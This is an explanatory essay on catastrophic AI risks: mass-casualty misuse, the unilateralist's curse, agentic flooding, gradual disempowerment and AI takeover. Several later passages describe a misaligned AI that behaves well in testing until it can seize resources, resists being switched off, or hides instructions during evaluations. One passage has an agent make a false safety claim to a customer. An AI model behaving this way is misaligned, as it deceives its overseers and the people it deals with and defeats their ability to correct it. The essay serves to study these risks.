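Wide access is to blame only for the attacks that would not have happened without it. Suppose one in a hundred people who want to carry out an attack could succeed with AI. If the same share could already succeed using textbooks and a search engine, AI has added nothing. If only one in ten thousand could succeed before, AI has multiplied the expected number of successful attacks by a hundred.

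The model multiplies its inputs, so errors in them multiply too. If the share willing and the share able could each be ten times higher or lower than the table assumes, the expected number of attacks without defences could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100, and the chance of at least one could be anywhere from 1% to near certainty. The model therefore can't be used to forecast a catastrophe, but it can be used to identify which facts would make one likely. The period also matters. A 1% chance every year adds up to about 50% over seventy years, which is much harder to tolerate than a 1% chance over a century.

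Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a similar model with two parameters, one for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is across its population and one for its psychology and society. He shows that the civilisation's lifetime is less than 1 divided by the product of the two. Using publication records to estimate how many people have the relevant knowledge, he predicts that human civilisation will survive for a median of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. He also suggests this as a reason we see no alien civilisations.

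The result depends heavily on how many people are counted as able to cause mass harm. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers the roughly 180,000 people who wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, the median time until that happened would be 3.8 years. But knowledge may not be enough without money, staff and equipment. If only 2,755 organisations or people had the means, the median would be 251 years.

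Experience already counts against the shorter figure. If 180,000 people had each posed that risk in every year from 2016 to 2025, the chance of getting through the decade without such a plague would have been about one in six. This suggests that most published geneticists either cannot make such a plague or are less likely to want to than the calculation assumes. The evidence is not decisive, partly because nobody would have survived such a plague to report it.

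Bostrom expects that halving the number of people who want mass harm would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10%. That is much less than in the illustrative case, where halving the number cuts the chance of an attack from 63% to 39%. His estimate is lower because he does not assume that we know how destructive the technology will be. It would take about 1,200 attackers to reach his threshold for devastation if each could kill a million people, but only one if each could kill everyone. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one, which is unlikely when the possibilities range over several orders of magnitude.

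### Well-meaning people who misjudge

The model includes only people who intend harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how people with good intentions can cause harm too, using the hypothetical example of a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing might help vaccine researchers, or it might help somebody make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

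When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a problem Bostrom and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If N people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, that chance is 23% for five people and 99% for a hundred. This can happen even if nobody in the group is malicious, selfish or unusually careless.

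The chance of error depends on how harmful the act is. In the paper's model, people's errors follow a bell curve. If the harm is as large as one standard deviation of those errors, each person has about a 16% chance of missing it, and with four people the chance that at least one of them misses it is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large, each person's chance falls to roughly 1 in 740, and it takes about 500 people to reach 50%. Small groups are fairly safe from obvious disasters, but a very large population may not be.

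History has some clear cases of one person or small group taking a risky step that others could have taken. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Until then, only four governments were thought to know, and all had kept it secret.

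The same problem arises with open-weight models. If ten developers have equally dangerous models and nine keep theirs closed, the tenth can still release its model online, where no one can recall it. Wide access then extends the problem to users, any of whom might publish a dangerous result because they think people should know about it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone hold back, for instance by following the law or by asking what a majority of those in the same position would choose. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference could agree on guidelines. But a billion AI users cannot identify and talk to one another as those scientists could, and many would not know that they were facing such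 a decision.

The paper raises a serious objection to its own principle, that dissidents and mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought this was wrong. The paper admits that history does not clearly support its case, and a reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, treats that as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and his co-authors answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that extra independence did them good.

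Counting cases is a poor way to settle this, since a few very large mistakes could outweigh many useful acts of defiance.

### Does such a technology exist?

Nielsen acknowledges that nobody yet knows a recipe for ruin. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several researchers who were working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned the work. Another candidate is a simple nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew of a design so simple that he did not want to describe it. But a bomb still needs fissile material, which governments control, and making mirror bacteria would take considerable expertise and resources. Better advice from an AI would not remove those obstacles by itself.

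In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen argues that an easy route to disaster could exist even if no one has found it by accident, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while someone who understands chemistry or biology can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and a spark to start a blaze that spread across the planet.

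The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but gives no reason to think that ours is. Nielsen nevertheless finds it "very likely" that superintelligence would uncover such recipes for ruin. His historical evidence is too weak to support that confidence. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons when its designers expected 6. The yield was a surprise, but producing it took a huge government programme, and a recipe for ruin would have to be cheap as well as surprising.

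In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series that showed this for guns, germs, hacking or any of the other things people often say it about. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Weapons became far more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

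This is good evidence against a steady rise in the danger from individuals, but weaker evidence against a black ball, because a sudden jump does not show up in earlier data. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of bombs that ended in 1944. AI might also shrink the support teams that Sandberg mentions. The candle maker's agent replaced a developer and an assistant, and an agent might replace some of a weapons project's staff in the same way, though the project would still need materials and people to handle them.

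Hanson's second objection draws on the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an extreme but unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an equally extreme one that calls for less. He complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of strong governance but not for new drawbacks, and Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves most of the drawbacks aside. A comment on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that the case for global surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Hanson's warning also applies to people who support wide access because they fear permanent tyranny, which is also an extreme scenario of unknown probability.

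### Are the willing also competent?

Some people want to end the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including people with scientific training. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders set out to cause the apocalypse they had predicted. They ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. According to a historian whom Nielsen cites, police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill more than four million people.

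The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. This supports both sides. A large, well-funded group wanted mass death and worked towards it for years, so the share of willing people is not zero. But its members did far less harm than their stockpile could in theory have caused. Nielsen says that many people with apocalyptic aims are mentally ill and not especially competent. If so, people who want mass harm are less likely than average to be able to cause it, and estimating the third factor in the model from the skills of ordinary users would be a mistake.

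Nielsen fears that AI would give people who want mass harm the competence they lack. Whether it can depends on why they fail. An AI could correct a mistaken plan, but it might do less for a group whose members fall out with each other or mishandle their equipment.

The share of willing people also depends on the weapon. In the easy nukes story, it includes extortionists and people seeking revenge as well as nihilists, because an attacker can destroy a city and hope to survive. A plague that might kill the attacker's own family would appeal to far fewer people. The technologies that need only one attacker may therefore be the ones that the fewest people are willing to use.

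### Are attempts independent?

The 63% figure is calculated as if the attempts were independent. Real attackers may belong to the same cult, read the same manifesto or copy one another. Bostrom expects the first nuclear attack in his scenario to give other people the idea.

Suppose the expected number of successful attacks is still 1, but they always come in groups of ten. The expected number of groups is then 0.1, and the chance of any attack falls from 63% to about 10%. This clustering makes civilisation safer if a single attack is enough to devastate it, but less safe if that takes several attacks close together, because a society that could recover from one might not recover from ten.

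Defences can also fail against many attackers at once. A filter that stops 99% of attempts may stop almost none once somebody finds a way round it and shares the method. The supplier of a closed model can then repair the filter, but with an open-weight model, one person can strip out the safeguards and post the altered copy for others to use.

Well-meaning users can also make the same mistake at once. If a hundred people independently judge whether an act is safe, each with a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 99%. If they all follow the advice of one AI with the same error rate, that chance falls to 5%, but when the AI is wrong, all hundred may act.

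## The view that ordinary users' automation is itself a hazard

Some researchers think that hundreds of millions of ordinary users could together do serious damage, even if none of them means any harm and their AI agents do what they ask. Users may benefit from actions that harm other people, which economists call externalities. Harm may also build up from so many small contributions that nobody is responsible for stopping it. And people may slowly lose influence as companies and governments stop needing them.

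Scale alone can turn a harmless act into a harmful one. A chatbot that persuades one person to spend their lunch break in Central Park has given good advice. The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) point out in *TASRA* that a million copies could send a million people there at once and ruin the park for all of them.

### A claims office with too many claims

Suppose an office compensates passengers for delayed trains, and its staff can read 1,000 claims a week. Each week 10,000 people could file a claim, but the form takes two hours. If they value their time at $15 an hour, filing costs them $30. About 1,000 people expect to receive more than that, so they file, and the office keeps up. The other 9,000 expect about $10 and don't file.

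Agents then cut the time to file a claim to two minutes, which is worth 50 cents. All 10,000 people now gain by filing. The office still reads 1,000 claims a week, so the backlog grows by 9,000 a week. After ten weeks, the backlog is 90,000 claims, and anyone who files a new one will wait 90 weeks for an answer.

The passengers' claims may all be valid, and every agent did its job. But each claim takes 2.4 minutes of the office's 40-hour week and delays everyone behind it by the same amount. If 90,000 people are behind it, the delays add up to 3,600 office hours, none of which affect the person who filed. The long queue won't deter many people, because $10 in two years is still worth two minutes of effort today.

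*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies the same process in real public services. It starts from the same assumption, that people send in a request when they expect it to be worth the trouble. This often fails to describe individuals but tends to describe whole populations well. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, for example, reports rose by 33%. The researchers also found 84 recent surges in demand that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI, though their method can't show how much of each surge AI caused.

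Agents can make claims longer as well as more numerous. If each claim takes twice as long to read, the office falls behind even when the number of claims stays the same, and a limit on claims per person won't help.

Two hours of paperwork was a poor way to decide who got paid, though, because it deterred people who struggle with forms as well as people with small claims. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could help claimants who can't afford a lawyer, and some of the 9,000 may be people the scheme exists to help. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate such burdens, or even keep them on purpose, because doing so holds down demand.

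The office could charge a fee of $29.50, which would bring the cost of filing back to $30 and the number of claims back to 1,000, but would be hardest on the poor. Hiring more staff would be fairer but slower. Schmitz and colleagues expect responses like these to stop most cases of flooding, although the quickest ones often make access less equal. The office could also let AI decide the claims. That might clear the backlog, but AI would then both write the claims and rule on them, and a public service would have lost most of the people who ran it.

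A slow compensation office is not a catastrophe, but externalities are more dangerous when they damage something that can't recover or that a society needs in an emergency. They are also harder to control when no single authority can charge a fee. No one can charge for every use of the atmosphere, for example, whereas a railway regulator can quickly start charging for claims.

### Harm with nobody responsible

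Critch and Russell sort the large-scale harms of AI into six types, according to who causes them and what those people intended. They first ask whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If so, they ask whether the group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it meant to do harm and whether it was acting for a state.

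| Type of harm | Who causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of whom is accountable | Trading programs from many firms set off a crash |
| Bigger than expected | A group that expected little effect | A chatbot's advice leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | A group that expected a large and beneficial effect | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another |
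| Wilful indifference | A group that foresees harm and carries on for profit | A company profits from problems that only its own product can solve |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals or terrorists | Terrorists build AI for an attack |
| State weaponisation | A government | An army uses AI in a civil war |

Diffusion of responsibility covers damage done by something nobody set out to build. In the 2010 flash crash, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Someone who uses AI for mass killing belongs instead under criminal weaponisation, and a ruler with an automated army belongs under state weaponisation.

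Critch and Russell also give a fictional example that would be harder to reverse. Scientists release a free program that predicts things about people from public information. Employers use it to avoid applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the arrests reinforce the program's predictions. Each employer has a defensible reason for using the program, but together they help push innocent people into crime.

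Agents make it harder to say who did what. Suppose the candle maker's agent starts three smaller agents to find customers, and one of them tells a gift shop that the candles have passed a fire safety test that was never done. Neither the candle maker nor the company that supplied the agent saw the message. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how chains of agents that start other agents can leave no one accountable. This may make people less careful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that developers might expect nobody to go to prison for what their systems decide, and that authorities might struggle to impose fines.

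A court could address the false safety claim by holding the candle maker liable for whatever his agents do, as employers are liable for their staff. He would then have a reason to check their work. But liability works badly when 10,000 people each cause a ten-thousandth of the harm, as the train passengers do. Suing each passenger would cost more than the harm that passenger did, and each could fairly reply that the queue would have been just as long without them.

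### An economy that nobody can steer

Critch's best-known example of diffused responsibility is the "production web", which he first described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that advises managers. The managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, so they let it run their staff. Companies that don't do this lose business to competitors.

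The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they prefer to deal with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to form a network with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most human workers have left with generous retirement packages. Goods are cheap, and most people are pleased.

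By this point the network can run without outside supplies. The companies trade in digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace the money. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts judge monopolies by whether they hurt consumers, and consumers are better off than ever. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

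Critch tells the story several ways to show that the order of events matters little. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the stricter ones relax theirs. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Shutting down a single company or correcting a single AI would achieve little if a competitor took its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure and to build AI that cares whether humans survive.

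The early steps of the story are ordinary economics, since firms already adopt software because their rivals have. The step where companies stop serving people needs the most defence, because companies' owners usually want profits they can spend. In the story, the AI learned its goals by imitating business leaders, and ended up with a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that nobody can inspect. So the AI is slightly misaligned after all, because although it never disobeys an order, its goals differ from what its owners would want if they understood them.

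Critch and Russell use fossil fuels as an example of an industry escaping control, since people built it and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. However, the oil industry has human owners, workers and customers who gain from keeping it going. The example shows how a powerful group can resist everyone else, but it is much weaker evidence that an industry could turn against its own shareholders.

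### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Some researchers think people could lose control even if no company ever turned on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people in order to function. Rulers depend on soldiers and officials, and employers depend on workers. Culture depends on people to make songs, news and ideas and hold beliefs, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out.

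The loss of influence could begin with choices as small as the candle maker's decision not to hire an assistant. One such decision changes nothing, but suppose most firms in a country make it:

1. Workers lose bargaining power, because employers no longer fear that they will leave.
2. Wages fall, so people have less to spend, and companies pay more attention to other buyers, including one another.
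3. The government collects less tax from wages and more from companies that run AI. It has less to lose from unhappy citizens and more to lose from unhappy companies.
4. Ministries and police forces automate to save money. Fewer officials remain who could refuse an order or report a crime.
5. AI produces more of what people read and watch, including the arguments about whether any of this matters.

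This sequence doesn't require anyone to want power. The changes also reinforce each other, so Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would correct another. People who had lost their economic influence might turn to the state for help, but money affects politics, and both affect what people come to see as normal.

Proponents of this view see a partial precedent in rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other resources and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Such governments are often less responsive to the public. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when citizens lose one source of leverage. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and drill its wells, and proponents worry that AI would remove those needs too.

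The same drift can happen in a single person's work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, considers human-AI teams whose output differs from what people alone would have valued. If those teams are faster or cheaper, competition will spread their work anyway.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple bargaining model to work out when being needed protects people. Humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans receive at least a share m, which keeps their labour and institutions going. Without them its productivity falls to a fraction θ, where 0 means that it depends on people completely and 1 means that it doesn't need them. Let h be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, a division that leaves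 both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

θ < 1 − (the larger of m and h)

An AI that gives people a share x keeps 1 − x and uses it at full productivity. If it does without people, it keeps everything but produces only θ times as much per unit. It therefore gains from the bargain only if 1 − x is greater than θ.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need only a tenth of the resources they used before to keep the same standard of living. If a tenth is also enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the AI gains from giving them that share as long as it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. Once it would lose less than that, it has no selfish reason to give them the share, however rich the world has become. People could still secure it by threatening to do damage, but if the AI no longer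 needed them at all, the damage would have to exceed a tenth of everything it could produce.

The result depends on θ rising as AI improves, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove. He also acknowledges that the dependence need not end, since new kinds of work for humans might keep appearing. If AI is only a tool, he notes, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. The same sum would then describe how much the owners of AI need everyone else.

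### Owners and voters

An obvious objection is that people will still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that income from capital would still go to humans. If AI systems were paid, people could easily make more of them until their wages barely covered the cost of running them, or tax those wages at more than 50%. The notes also argue that political leaders and company bosses would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and strong reasons to listen.

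The author expects most people to lose power to a small elite before humanity as a whole loses it to AI. The author guesses that if developers solve alignment, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Owners might be able to look after people at little cost to themselves. If one owner reinvests all the returns on a fortune and another spends 5% of the returns on other people, the second fortune will have grown about 6,300-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold. The second owner will have fallen behind, but not by enough to become powerless. Keeping people in charge could cost far more. If waiting for human approval halved a company's growth rate, the company would have grown only 100-fold in the same time.

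*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that owners needn't slow anything down, because they could let their AI make money without oversight and then collect the proceeds. That works if the AI still serves them after years without being checked. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well aligned the AI has to be. An AI that follows instructions and doesn't seek power may be aligned well enough for a day's work but not for running a fortune unsupervised for decades.

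Even if owners keep control, people who own almost nothing would have to rely on their votes, and a vote matters only if someone carries out the result. Switching off a harmful system could also become very expensive. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to it, but have no workable alternative. Independent backups, staff who still know how to do the work and regular practice at switching over would lower the cost. Competitive firms are most tempted to skip these precautions before anyone needs them, when they are cheapest to put in place.

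### Agreements that AI could help people make

AI might also help people solve the problems it creates. In the production web scenario, everyone dies only because people fail to agree on when to stop it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that agreement should be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. This discourages cheating, since a party that breaks its word can expect the others to break theirs later. Gradual change also leaves time to notice problems and respond, which a sudden coup might not.

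Good advice isn't always enough, however. A truthful agent could tell each train passenger that the many small claims were making the queue longer for everyone, and each would still gain by filing. The passengers would need an enforceable agreement, and AI could help with that too. Their agents might negotiate a rule that only claims above $30 go to the office, with a cheap automatic payment for the rest, and check that everyone keeps to it. This would be a real gain, because people have rarely been able to negotiate in groups of 10,000. The railway would still have to take part, and passengers whose agents stayed outside the agreement could take advantage of it.

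People may also prefer not to hear the truth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the theory, then makes the best case for it and reports that the result was more convincing than expected. The scenario has about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for customers. Handing more decisions to slightly misaligned AI gives users an advantage over other people, so they adopt beliefs that justify doing it. They choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. A minority keeps using honest assistants, but everyone else dismisses its warnings as an attack on their way of life. Access to truthful AI doesn't help much in this scenario because most people don't want it.

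### The record of earlier automation

Predictions that machines would make workers useless have failed before, because people whose jobs were destroyed by farm machinery and computers moved into others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people better at the rest, whereas AI may learn the new tasks as quickly as people do. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks that most humans might have well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Smith argues that because the supply of AI is limited, it would be most profitable to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave the rest to people. He allows that this might not hold if people can turn energy into more computing power, because it might then be profitable to divert the energy that humans live on.

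Regulators have dealt with diffuse harms too. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food, which no one can notice in a single meal but which damages the mind over time. Regulators solved that problem with testing and compulsory records. Critch and Russell want something similar for algorithms, along with an institution that could watch AI activity worldwide and check that humanity can still shut it down or redirect it.

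This record is encouraging about specific harms that a regulator can measure, such as lead or an overloaded office. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because earlier protections were won by people who had leverage, such as workers who obtained shorter hours and safer factories partly by refusing to work. If AI removes that leverage, people may have to secure their protections while their work is still needed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, for example, tracking how much influence people retain and taxing AI revenue to share the money and support human participation.

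### What would change under central control

Wide access makes overload more likely, because more people can file claims, send messages or place orders with almost no effort. A central operator could see the total and limit it. The supplier of a closed model could also do this, even with a billion users, by making agents take account of how many others are doing the same thing. Nobody could impose such a limit on every copy of an open-weight model. But a single owner can also create externalities. A monopoly that polluted a river would still harm other people, and fewer of them would be in a position to object.

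Responsibility is also easier to assign when one organisation builds and runs the AI, but that doesn't mean anyone can hold it to account. Three of the harms in Critch and Russell's table (bigger than expected, worse than expected and wilful indifference) need only one careless developer, and a ruler who controls the courts can be clearly responsible for a disaster and go unpunished. The worldwide monitor that Critch and Russell propose would raise the same concern, because whoever ran it would know a great deal about everybody else. They leave open whether its reports should go to the public, to governments or to some other body.

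Competition drives the production web, so a true monopoly on AI would remove much of the pressure behind it. Control by a handful of companies or states would not, because even two rivals would compete. Gradual disempowerment could happen whether access to AI is concentrated or widespread. A ruler whose AI did all the work would need the population as little as a fully automated market would, and might reach that point faster, because one order can automate a whole civil service. Under wide access, the change would come through millions of separate decisions, so people would have more time to notice it, but no single person could reverse it.

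An AI agent gives a candle maker bargaining power only if it produces something that others can't easily get from their own agents. Wide access could also help if it let people choose between competing suppliers. Mohseni finds that when AI variants that keep more resources for themselves tend to spread, alignment lasts only as long as somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones, and customers can impose such a penalty by leaving. Wide access would let more people leave, but it would also produce many more altered models for them to judge.

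## The view that the strongest AI should stay in few hands, or not be built

Some people who fear a single ruler think that wide access to the most capable AI would be even worse, so they would rather have one person or a small group control it. Others think that who owns the AI matters little when nobody can control it, and they want governments to stop anyone from building it. Both groups are talking about AI that is far more capable than the candle maker's agent and could invent new weapons, rapidly build better AI or overpower a state.

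### Why fewer controllers might be safer

Unlike a rifle, which gives its owner a fixed amount of power, a sufficiently advanced AI could quickly increase its owner's power by designing better weapons, or a better AI that designs still better weapons. Rivals with such systems could never be sure how strong the others would be next month.

Supporters of concentration think spreading powerful AI would break the balance that usually keeps rivals at peace. Suppose two sides each have a powerful AI, and peace is worth 8 to each of them. A side that launches a successful surprise attack gets 10 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 2 instead of 0), although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings usually discourage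 this kind of betrayal, but not if the first strike leaves nobody able to retaliate.

The numbers are based on the assumption that winning is worth more than peace. Most people with a comfortable life would probably disagree, and two cautious governments might trust each other enough to hold back. Among a million owners, however, somebody is much more likely to want to win or to expect an attack. Supporters of concentration accept that something like nuclear deterrence might work for a while, but doubt it would last if AI kept finding new ways to strike first.

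Defences might prevent this, but they would have to work against every kind of weapon AI could devise. The alternative is to stop people from building the weapons, which means watching laboratories, factories and data centres. As equipment became smaller and cheaper, inspectors would have to look into more private places. Whoever ran this surveillance would have the kind of power that wide access was supposed to prevent. Several parties might share the job, using encryption and AI inspectors that answer security questions without revealing anything else, but so far this is only an idea.

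This argument applies only to AI strong enough to threaten everyone. Someone can accept it and still think that today's open-weight models make the world safer, and that access should stay wide until AI reaches that point. Deciding when it has is difficult, and would probably fall to the government or company in the lead, which would gain the most from cutting everyone else off.

### Would a secure ruler become kinder?

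Supporters of concentration also think that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence might be much better than history suggests. Many past rulers were cruel because they were frightened, greedy or badly informed. A king who lost his throne could expect to be killed, perhaps with his family. Leopold II of Belgium wanted rubber from the Congo. Under Khrushchev, a Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised to triple meat production, and his region slaughtered so many animals that it crippled later production.

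On this view, a ruler with superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would not need anyone's labour, and could get an honest answer to any question. A ruler who wished other people even slightly more good than harm would make everyone rich, since that would take only one instruction, and might become a better person over centuries of safety and reflection. A sadist or someone with no empathy at all would be the exception. A supporter might put the chance of getting a ruler like that at 1 to 10%, but this is a guess, because nobody has ever held this kind of power.

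Critics draw the opposite lesson from Leopold. He ruled both Belgium and the Congo, and treated the Belgians far better. His character was the same in both places, but the Belgians could hold him to account. Greed like his for rubber doesn't explain every such case either. The early United States had little need for Native Americans' labour, and settlers drove them off their land. A ruler who could easily afford to look after everybody might prefer to give the space to people, or newly created beings, that he liked better.

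The ruler's values might also never improve. People often change because they fail at something, or because somebody they depend on objects. A three-year-old with unlimited power and an AI that granted every wish would be safe, but might never grow up. An adult ruler would start with a more developed character, but could still choose comfort and entertainment over difficult questions about how to live.

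An honest AI adviser would help only if the ruler wanted one. Leaders often like to hear that they are right, and the US government has already pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions on how it uses the company's AI. A ruler could ask for a more flattering adviser, and would then hear less and less about his mistakes. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that in ordinary life, people with broadly similar amounts of power influence and depend on one another, which steers them towards decent behaviour, and that concentrated power could remove that pressure.

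History partly supports the critics. Famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule, and independent India has had none on that scale. That is good evidence for giving people a say over those who govern them, but it doesn't show that each person should have a superintelligence. History also can't separate the effect of power from the effect of fear, because every powerful ruler so far has had something to fear. A ruler might become kinder once he is secure, but relying on that would be reckless, because nobody could remove him if he didn't.

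### One ruler, a committee or a million people

Even supporters of concentration tend to think that a small group would be safer than one person, but a group's safety also depends on whether its members can act alone. Suppose each possible ruler has a 5% chance of being monstrous. If five of them share one AI and decide by majority vote, the chance that monstrous rulers hold a majority is about 0.1%. If each of the five has their own AI and can act alone, as in the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one is monstrous is 23%.

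Adding people therefore makes the world safer if they have to agree and more dangerous if each can act alone. Real groups would be less safe than calculated, because people who seize power together choose one another and may share the same faults. The AI would also have to refuse any member who tried to use it against the rest.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that roughly 10,000 to 1 million people should hold power if the aim is to reach a nearly ideal future, assuming they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. The analysis leaves out some other objections to concentrated power, such as the unfairness of coups and the kind of people who tend to win them. Including these objections would probably raise the estimate.

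This result doesn't support the idea that fewer people in control is always better. It also doesn't show that everyone needs their own superintelligence, because a million people are only about one in 8,000 of the world's population. A large assembly that controlled a single system could have the same diversity without giving each member a weapon.

### If nobody can control it

All of this assumes that a superintelligence would obey somebody. *The Problem*, by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that one built with anything like today's methods would not. Developers adjust an AI's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and they can't yet read those weights well enough to tell what its goals are. Evolution shows how this process can produce unintended goals. It shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but gave them a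 taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

Resources and freedom of action help with nearly any goal, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reasons to take what people need and to stop them from switching it off. Testing might not reveal the wrong goal, because an AI that planned to take over would behave well until it could succeed. The takeover might leave no one alive to learn from the mistake.

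MIRI cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluations. The experiment is weaker evidence that hidden aims will arise on their own, because the researchers deliberately gave the model its instructions.

MIRI argues that whoever built the first superintelligence would not really own it, because the machine would be in control. If that is right, a superintelligence built by a democracy would be no safer than one built by a dictatorship. The institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most cited researchers, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number, though he has also said he thinks the risk is above 50%.

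The effect of having more developers depends heavily on which of these figures is closer to the truth. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of building a superintelligence that escapes control and kills everyone. Ten independent projects would together carry a 65% risk, which is a strong reason to have fewer. If the chance is 90% per project, even one project is disastrous, and a second only raises the risk to 99%. Projects that use the same methods would probably share the same flaws, so the number of projects would matter less in both cases.

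### Why winning the race might not help

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that advanced AI would absorb power rather than grant it. He asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than she does. She could approve their proposals, but she could hardly understand or check them. A person in charge of a superintelligence would have even less control, and Aguirre compares them to a fern trying to run General Motors. Even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wants, the fern could not enforce them.

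The comparison to a fern exaggerates, because a fern can't say what it wants or notice that something has gone wrong. People already manage experts whose work they don't fully understand, and they could use other AI to check a powerful system's work. But they would have to trust the checker, and Aguirre doubts that a chain of ever more capable AI systems would pass on a person's wishes intact. He also says the formal results on uncontrollability fall short of a proof, and he allows that people could show a system built by quite different methods to be safe.

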